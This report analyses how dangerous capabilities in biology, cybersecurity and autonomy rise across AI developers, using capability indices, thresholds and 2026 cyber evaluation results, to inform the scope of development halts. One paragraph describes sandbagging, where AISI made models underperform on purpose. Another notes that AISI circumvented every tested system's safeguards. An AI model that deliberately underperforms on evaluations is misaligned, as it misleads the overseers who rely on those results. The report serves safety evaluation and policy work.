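# How dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy differ between AI developers

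## What is being compared, and why it matters for a halt

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Most of that testing covers biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, which is the ability to carry out long tasks, such as AI research, without human guidance. The companies also publish policies on what they will do when a model becomes too capable in one of these areas. The usual response is stronger safeguards, but a company may also hold back a release or stop development.

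The policies set separate thresholds for separate fields. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model has crossed the threshold in cybersecurity. Before halting anything in response, the developer or a government needs to know, at least roughly, whether rivals' models have crossed it too or soon will, and whether the same model's abilities in biology are now more worrying. Halting one company does little good if its competitors are a month behind, and halting all of them is a drastic response to a problem that only one company has.

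### The hazard domains

A *hazard domain* is an area of capability that could enable severe harm. This report covers biology, cybersecurity and autonomy.

For biology, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can help fix a failed experiment. In one set of questions from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the model gets a picture a beginner might take in the laboratory, such as one of a dish of bacterial colonies, and a beginner's question about it. AISI compares the model's answers with those of human experts. The worry is that novices often get stuck when they have only written instructions, and a model that is good at troubleshooting could help them continue.

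For cybersecurity, AISI builds a "cyber range", a network of computers that stands in for a real target. The model has to move through the network alone and collect a series of hidden text snippets, each of which takes several successful steps to reach.

Autonomy is the most loosely defined category. AISI includes simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial firm's identity checks and buying computing power. AI research also belongs here, because a model that helps build its successors faster could speed up progress in every other ability. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, relied heavily on a task named Budget NanoGPT Speedrun to assess the research ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The name comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible.

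These domains overlap. A long cyberattack is also autonomous work. AISI credits much of the progress in designing plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) to models' skill at searching databases and using software, which isn't biological knowledge. Because tests in different domains draw on some of the same skills, their scores will tend to move together to some extent.

### Thresholds, triggers and the reach of a halt

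A *threshold* is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes limits based on estimated risk, on the computing power used in training, and on how far a model would contribute to a particular harmful scenario. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but a bigger training run doesn't always produce a more dangerous model. For cybersecurity, most companies have settled on limits based on ability.

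Developers set their cyber thresholds at different abilities. Amazon's threshold is a model that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. One of Meta's thresholds is a model that can carry out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network by itself. A model could plausibly cross Amazon's threshold but not Meta's. If one company reports a crossing and its rival doesn't, the difference may come entirely from how they define their thresholds.

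A domain can have more than one threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. A system card is the safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a model. The lower threshold, CB-1, is the ability to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. The higher, CB-2, is the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

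A *trigger* is a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, or that nobody can rule this out, and it sets off a required response. People make these findings separately for each domain, often on messy evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, judged it far from substituting for the company's own researchers, and saw no indication that it could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. Outsiders can accept some of these verdicts and reject others. For example, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Anthropic's next release had not reached CB-2 but objected to the company's decision on AI research. Mowshowitz called such assessments "a function of vibes", but granted that they mostly lead to good decisions.

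A *single-domain halt* is a stop to training or development triggered by one hazard domain alone. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 comes close, since one domain largely prompted it.

A halt that named only a released model would not cover the rest of its lineage. A *lineage* is a model together with the models built from it or from the same training programme, including versions that the public never sees. Anthropic, for example, saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR assessed in September 2026 was an early snapshot, and Anthropic released the finished model in November.

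*Halt scope* is the set of developers, models and training runs that a halt stops. The narrowest scope might be a single training run. A wider one could cover the whole model lineage, everything the company trains, or other companies' models as well. A halt could also stop only the cybersecurity part of training, if that part can be separated from the rest.

### How a model gets its abilities

To some extent it does. Developers make a model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, they run a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, the *weights*, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Predicting a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting computer code takes some knowledge of programming, so the model gains some ability in many fields. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into something useful. Developers do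 much of the training on hard tasks through *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights towards the attempts that score well. A typical task might be to repair a program until it passes its tests.

A developer's choices matter at both stages. The results of pretraining depend on the data mix, which the developer chooses. Anthropic describes the mix for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a proprietary combination of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which it then filtered, but it gives no proportions. Filtering is one way to deliberately lower a model's capability in a single domain, because a developer can leave out the most dangerous material. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains benign ones, though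 how precisely this works in practice remains unclear.

RL leaves even more room for specialisation, because developers choose which tasks to train on. AISI found in its research on political persuasion that small open models post-trained for persuasion could rival much larger and more expensive ones. Persuasion isn't one of the hazard domains here, but targeted training probably works in other domains too. RL is also likely to affect the domains differently, because it works best when results are quick and easy to check. A computer can check within seconds whether a program runs or a break-in succeeded, while an experiment that involves growing cells takes days and a laboratory.

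What a company sells may also affect which dangerous capabilities its models develop. Anthropic, for example, promotes Claude Fable 5.2 for coding, finance and the sciences. Finding ordinary bugs in a large body of code takes much of the same skill as finding the bugs that let an attacker in, so a developer that trains heavily for its programming customers may end up with a strong hacking model without aiming for one. A developer with mostly pharmaceutical customers might similarly produce a model that is strong in biology. Companies publish so little about their data and training tasks that outsiders mostly have to infer them from test scores.

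### What a score reflects

A score combines what a model can do, what it agrees to do, and what the software around it lets it do. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much these can differ. Anthropic launched both on November 9, 2026, and says they are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations with a legitimate use in security or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones.

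A *refusal* happens when a model, or a safeguard around it, declines a task. Refusals can be hard to spot with Fable because the user may still get an answer from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5. A tester who ran a set of hacking problems on Fable 5.2 would therefore have measured Opus 4.8 on some of them.

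Users have mistaken the effect of safeguards for a change in the model itself. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recalls that in July 2026 users insisted the earlier Fable 5 had become dumber. An outside testing firm then showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Safeguards can also affect results on work unrelated to hacking. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, paddo notes a gap of 5.1 points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote.

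For the newer pair, Anthropic gives Mythos 5.2's results in the cybersecurity and protein-design rows of its table, where Fable's would mean little. Mythos 5.2's results are the right ones to compare with a threshold, which concerns what the model can do. Fable's results are closer to what an ordinary customer gets, and they matter for the decision to release. They are little reassurance about the ability itself, because AISI found ways around the safeguards in every system it had tested up to late 2025. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

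A model might also deliberately underperform without refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI was able to make models sandbag by instructing them to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, though the search could only detect reasoning that models wrote out.

The *harness* (AISI calls it a scaffold) is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a task. It can change a score substantially. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tool access in one leading model's harness, and the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to its weights. With their best harness, the model also reached a 25% success rate on about 13% of the text budget it needed with an unoptimised one. So when one company's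 model beats another's by ten points, and each company ran the test in its own harness, the gap might be due to the harnesses rather than the models.

### Two questions

This report uses the cases to examine whether one developer's dangerous capabilities rise together across hazard domains, and whether different developers' capabilities rise together within the same domain.

These two questions are separate, and a yes to one doesn't settle the other. Every company may be improving at hacking at about the same pace, because they all sell coding tools, while their progress in biology differs. A cyber trigger at one company would then be a warning about the whole industry but very weak evidence about biology. Or one company may be pulling ahead in everything at once. The same trigger would then be a reason to look hard at that company's biology results, and its rivals could reasonably ask why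 they should stop.

The question of whether these capabilities rise together is unlikely to have a clean yes or no answer. Epoch AI, a research group, has found that benchmark scores share one large dimension and a smaller second one, so it is almost certain that capabilities rise together to some extent. The scope of a halt should depend on how much variation in a particular domain those dimensions leave unexplained, and on whether the developers behind the leader take three weeks or a year to catch up.

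Comparing developers is hard because they rarely take the same test under the same conditions. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 compares Mythos 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from its own unique tasks. Comparing domains within one developer avoids that problem, but 60% on a hacking test and 60% on a biology test can't be compared directly. Relating them requires an outside reference, such as how human experts or other companies' models perform on the same two tests.

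## Epoch AI's finding of one shared dimension and a smaller one

One possible outside reference is a large table of scores from many models on many tests. If the models that do well in mathematics nearly always do well in programming too, a single number per model can replace much of the table. That number estimates *general capability*, the part of a model's performance that many different tests have in common. A *domain residual* is how far a model scores above or below what its general capability predicts in one domain. The smaller the residuals are, the more reason there is to worry about a model's biology capabilities when it sets off a cyber trigger.

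### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often use *principal component analysis* (PCA) to look for shared patterns in such a table. Suppose, for example, that developers A and B each release three generations of models, and B's scores are the same as A's but with the two domains swapped.

| Generation | A, cyber | A, biology | B, cyber | B, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
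| 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

On a chart with cyber scores on the horizontal axis and biology scores on the vertical axis, the six models form a narrow band that runs diagonally upwards. The first component in PCA is the line along which the points spread out most, which here is that diagonal. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores, with equal positive weights for cyber and biology. The second component is the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread. With two tests, only one line is at right angles to the first, and a model's position along it amounts to its cyber score minus its biology score.

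The usual measure of spread is *variance*. In this example, the first component accounts for 96% of the variance and the second for 4%. The second component contains everything that distinguishes the two companies, with all of A's models on one side and all of B's on the other, even though a researcher might reasonably dismiss 4% as noise.

The calculation works the same way with forty benchmarks, although nobody can draw the chart. If the first component is large and has positive weights on every test, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Later components mix positive and negative weights, so they describe contrasts, such as strong programming with weak vision. The calculation yields only the weights, and people have to decide what, if anything, those weights mean.

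### The second component is Claude

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran this analysis in late 2025 on the scores behind Epoch's index and published it as *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Burnham included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, Burnham used the best one.

The table had gaps because testers don't run every model on every benchmark. To fill a gap, Burnham took the five models with the most similar results and averaged their scores on the missing test, giving closer matches more weight. The averaging used a scale that stretches out both ends, so a rise from 95% to 98% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 53%. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it may make a model look more like those five than it really is. If the closest matches for a Claude model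 are mostly other Claude models, it could also exaggerate how much Claude models resemble each other.

The first component captured about half of the variance. Burnham calls it general capability because all its weights were positive and fairly similar. The largest was 0.30, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, had a weight of 0.29, and OTIS Mock AIME, a mock mathematics competition, had 0.28. SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, had 0.23, and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had 0.19.

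The second component had a much odder set of weights. These are the largest:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
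| VPCT | Predict simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

Burnham first read a high score on this component as meaning that a model was good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and, for some reason, bad at maths. A colleague's interpretation was "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's (two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), and the five lowest were all OpenAI's (GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o).

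PCA finds a largest component even in random numbers, so Burnham also ran it on random tables of the same shape. The first component of the real data was far larger than anything in the random tables, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component's size is weak evidence that it is real, but noise would be unlikely to put five models from one company at the top and five from another at the bottom. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 also ended up at the same end despite differing greatly in general capability, as B's three generations do in the invented example.

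None of the benchmarks weighted most heavily in either component tests hacking or dangerous biology. The study is good evidence that developers' models have lasting capability profiles, at least among models from 2024 and 2025, but it provides very little direct evidence about the hazard domains.

### "Deep" and "contingent"

Burnham gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund all the work at once.

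AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Some years later, language models that had only learned to predict the next word of web text began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

As long as every large developer invests in everything, benchmark scores barely distinguish the two explanations, because the scores would look much the same under either. If a company did no work on biology for a year, its biology scores would stall under the contingent explanation but keep rising along with its coding scores under the deep one. Burnham proposes a different test, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for and check whether it tracks general capability, as it should if the deep explanation is right. But outsiders can't see a model's training data,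 so they don't know what is unusual for it. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

Burnham counts the second component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham is more persuaded by developers' spending on specialised RL tasks. If skills transferred freely, developers would have less reason to buy training tasks for one industry after another, although they might be buying them and getting broad transfer too.

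Even under the contingent explanation, hacking and biology capabilities will both rise if every leading company is paying to improve everything. A cyber trigger is therefore a good reason to check biology whichever explanation is right. Stopping only the cybersecurity part of training could work if the contingent explanation is right, but under the deep one, the model would probably keep getting better at hacking as it improved at everything else.

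### Models from different years

Epoch AI later compared its benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Ranks are a better choice than raw scores here because some benchmarks are *saturated*, meaning the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The median correlation across 15 benchmarks was 0.73 (Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 elsewhere in the same write-up). Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

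The difference is small: on these figures, a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as its rank on another coding test. But Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other tests.

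For the invented developers, the correlation between cyber and biology scores is 0.92 across all six models, even though A leads in cyber and B leads in biology in all three generations. Subtracting each generation's average from its scores changes the correlation to −1. Someone who saw only the 0.92 might wrongly assume that the leader in cyber also leads in biology.

The 0.92 figure is a good reason to expect both companies' next models to be stronger in both domains, but it doesn't imply that the company that should be stopped because of its models' hacking abilities is also the one that should be stopped because of their biology abilities.

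Real models' scores show a less extreme pattern than those of the invented ones. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models with complete scores on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, and the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each test's scores by release date and analysed only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance. All ten correlations between pairs of tests stayed positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So a model that scores above the trend for its release date in mathematics also tends to do so in science.

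Removing the effect of release date doesn't remove the effect of size, though. A company's flagship and its cheap small model can come out on the same day and differ on nearly every test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often just a proxy for model size. Kearns built an alternative method in which size affects a model's abilities and those abilities affect its scores. On a large set of results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared, and the method predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an approach based on size-related trends. A high correlation across a mixture of large and small models is therefore weak evidence about how rival companies' flagships compare at the same moment, which is the comparison that matters most for a halt.

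Krakauer also argues that the shared dimension is weakening. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. A weaker shared dimension would fit with developers starting to specialise, but the later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is far too few to settle the question.

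After removing the first component, Krakauer also finds an average correlation of −0.24 between the five tests. This is little evidence that models trade one skill for another, because arithmetic alone gives an average of about −0.25. When five tests have nearly equal weights, what remains of each model's scores has to add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative ones on others.

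### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a full table, which is why Burnham had to fill gaps. Epoch's regular measure avoids this. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single scale of general capability that, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It rests on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The formula for a model's expected score is:

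expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly that score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at 140 to 59% for a model at 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, but it gives little information about models far above or below that difficulty.

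Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Models don't all need scores on the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

A single number can't show that a model is much stronger in one field than in others. Epoch AI calls the assumption behind the ECI over-simplified, and warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. A regulator who tested only models above some ECI could miss the kind of model that a single-domain halt is meant for.

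Epoch therefore also fits the index to one domain at a time, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that domain. The new estimate is the value of *C* that minimizes the sum of squared errors between the formula's predictions and the model's actual scores, with a small correction. Suppose a model has a general ECI of 150, and a hacking test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 50%. If the model actually scores 73%, that test alone would put it at about 160, a domain residual of 10 points.

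These versions can't show whether one domain is growing faster than another, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If AI had improved enormously at hacking and hardly at all at biology between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the cyber and biology versions would both still rise from 130 to 150. They can still show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models moving from below their general ECI to above it. The reference points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, versions of which were at opposite ends of Burnham's second component. If Epoch holds both at fixed values in every domain, as its description implies, neither can show a residual, and every other model's residual depends partly on these two models' peculiarities.

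Even so, the domain versions can be used to check Burnham's result. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, scored above their general ECI in software engineering. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general ECI, closer than earlier models did. A developer's relative strength in one domain can evidently last for years while its relative weakness in another fades.

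The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 and refitted the whole set to make a cybersecurity version, the *Cyber ECI*. The general ECI shown beside it comes from a separate fit, so the difference between the two is a rougher measure of a residual than the equivalent for mathematics. The added tests also differ in what they measure and how they are scored. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version with about fifteen benchmarks to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of those benchmarks measured the ability to exploit known flaws rather than find new ones. Some counted a single attempt at each task, while one of OpenAI's counted a success if any of twelve attempts worked. Epoch's documentation describes no equivalent index for biology.

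### How many dimensions other researchers find

The number of dimensions found varies a lot between studies. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival way of evaluating models, notes that one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight dimensions, including long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning, among 60 models and 44 tasks.

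These results conflict less than they seem to. Maimon and colleagues used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that keeps only the variance that tests share. They assumed from the start that the skills were uncorrelated, and chose eight skills partly by a rule of thumb that tends to keep too many. Burnham's comparison with random tables would probably have kept fewer. For hazard domains, their more useful finding is that the dimensions often cut across subjects. For example, two question-answering tests fell under different skills, and an arithmetic test fell under the same skill as a summarization test. "Cybersecurity" might likewise be several abilities, some closer to ordinary programming than to each other.

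The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changing groups of models and narrow sets of tests. An ability can show up as a dimension only if models differ in it. When no model could complete a long cyberattack, a test of one would have given every model zero and added nothing to any component. The same happens once every leading model passes a test. The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a task requires, which avoids the problem but requires someone to choose the abilities.

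The choice of tests clearly affected the results of Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026). Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, analysed 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite, so the safety dimension isn't surprising, and Ai2 notes that a different mix could produce different dimensions. If hacking tests had replaced the safety suite, the second dimension might well have been hacking.

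### Studies that include dangerous knowledge

Ai2's set included one test of hazardous capability, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a quiz on knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems. Ai2 reverses the scoring, so a model does well if it lacks the knowledge or refuses to give it. These reversed scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, meaning models with stronger reasoning tended to know more dangerous material. Their correlation with the safety dimension was 0.21, too weak to count as significant. All 100 models had open weights and dated from March 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't cover the current leaders.

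An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), measured general capability with PCA on ordinary benchmarks. The first component explained about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. The study then compared general capability with WMDP scores separately for each subject. With WMDP's backwards scoring reversed, the rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The correlations with training compute were nearly the same, which fits Kearns's suspicion about size.

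This is the best direct evidence that dangerous knowledge rises with general capability in both biology and cybersecurity, and it's fairly strong. But a correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variance in the rankings unexplained (1 − 0.86² is 0.26). The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, which would push the correlations up for the reason Epoch gives. And a quiz tests only knowledge, so a model can correctly answer questions about how a class of software flaw works and still fail to break into any system.

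A more useful study for deciding on a halt would test whether models that are better at hacking than their general capability predicts are also better than predicted at dangerous biology. If they were, a cyber trigger would deserve a much broader response. Even a very high correlation between each domain and general capability can't show whether this is true.

Some researchers at Google DeepMind think developers should track both a model's general level of capability and the exceptions to it. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that a rise in the general "floor" makes dangerous spikes more likely, because planning a biological attack or a computer break-in takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. But they warn that anyone who tracks only the floor could miss a spike. They argue these points without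 measuring them, since their worked example covers only two models and two tests, and neither test is in a hazard domain.

Measurement errors also affect spikes the most. One bad score may barely change an average over 41 benchmarks, but a domain residual may rest on a handful of tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that the prompts, settings and scripts that turn a model's output into a score can distort claims that a model is specialised. Fixing faults in this setup can shift a score by more than 80 percentage points. A model that appears unusually bad at security may have written its answers in a format that the script didn't recognise.

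## Cybersecurity in 2026: Anthropic's lead and how long it lasted

Researchers have more tests for cybersecurity than for biology or autonomy, and in 2026 several developers' models were tested on the same ones. On April 7, Anthropic gave the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, access to Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so dangerous that it committed up to $100 million of free use to the programme. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and sceptics soon pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had not caused a catastrophe.

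Epoch AI checked the sceptics' claim with its Cyber ECI, comparing both models with the straight-line trend in scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so on that trend a model like it would not have arrived until about November. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5). The gap between the two models was equivalent to four or five months of ordinary progress. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be smaller, but Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at attacking known flaws.

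### Why the two models had looked equal

Some testers had used an early snapshot, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Glasswing companies received a much stronger one in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the institute's first report on Mythos Preview also used an older checkpoint, and that a newer one did better. A company that tested only the early checkpoint against a threshold would have underestimated how capable the model would be later in training.

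The other problem was that benchmarks were saturated. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, two of the most widely used tests, which left little room for it to beat GPT-5.5. AISI's set of short hacking tasks was also saturated. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

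Anthropic had this problem at the launch, when it found no public test of writing attacks that was hard enough for the model. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared soon after and account for much of Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber ECI. Anthropic worked with the researchers who made them, which is a small reason for caution about the size of that lead.

### The simulated networks

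AISI's cyber ranges are harder to saturate because the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview finished the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished it.

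These results point in the same direction as Epoch AI's, but they add less evidence than they seem to. With ten attempts each, two equally good models that succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons. Epoch AI also used scores from "The Last Ones" to calculate the Cyber ECI, so the two sources partly rely on the same evidence. Both ranges are small networks with no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network.

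GPT-5.5 had also made a large jump. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably finish had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends. Anthropic was ahead in April, but its closest rival was also improving faster, as one would expect if the two companies' models gain hacking ability together.

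### CyScenarioBench and the other developers

The gap was much wider for some other companies. CyScenarioBench, made by the security-testing firm Irregular, asks a model to carry out long attacks from beginning to end. Epoch AI collected these scores from the developers' own reports:

| Model | Developer | Released | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 0% |
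| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 36.7% |

Age explains part of this. Gemini 3 Pro came out seven months before Mythos 5, and at AISI's doubling rate, the best models at that time could handle tasks only about a third as long as the best models could seven months later. Age can't explain Muse Spark's score of zero, because Meta released it in the same month as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse than the Mythos models, scoring 16.6%.

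This test counts only complete attacks, so a model can carry out every step but the last and still score zero. Meta's slightly newer Muse Spark 1.1 later scored respectably on an index that gives credit for partial progress.

Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different companies were comparable. They may no longer have been by November, when Anthropic described each lab's tasks as unique in a footnote to its newer scores.

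### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then build an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it. The evidence for a jump in 2026 is much stronger for building exploits than for finding weaknesses.

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build working exploits from flaws that Mozilla had since fixed in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. The Cyber ECI is also based mostly on tests of building exploits, so the 7-month lead is mainly in that skill.

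Epoch AI found no public benchmark that could still separate the best models at finding flaws in source code, so it counted published flaws instead. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase suggests a much better model, but Glasswing also came with a great deal of free computing. If the companies had used as much computing to search with older models, they might have found many of the same flaws.

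Glasswing companies were mostly impressed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But the startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since recognising a flaw someone else has already found is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

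The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a data transfer library that many other programs use. Experts have checked its code unusually thoroughly, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that older AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had very few flaws left, in which case even a far better model would have seemed no better than the earlier tools.

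Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Being good at exploits helps with both, because a model can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That saves security teams a lot of time and would save attackers time too.

Irregular later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on sets of short tasks. Average success at researching and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. A single cyber threshold can therefore cover abilities that improve at very different rates.

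### OpenAI goes ahead

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. By September 1 it had rated the model Critical. GPT-6 Astra went on sale later that month.

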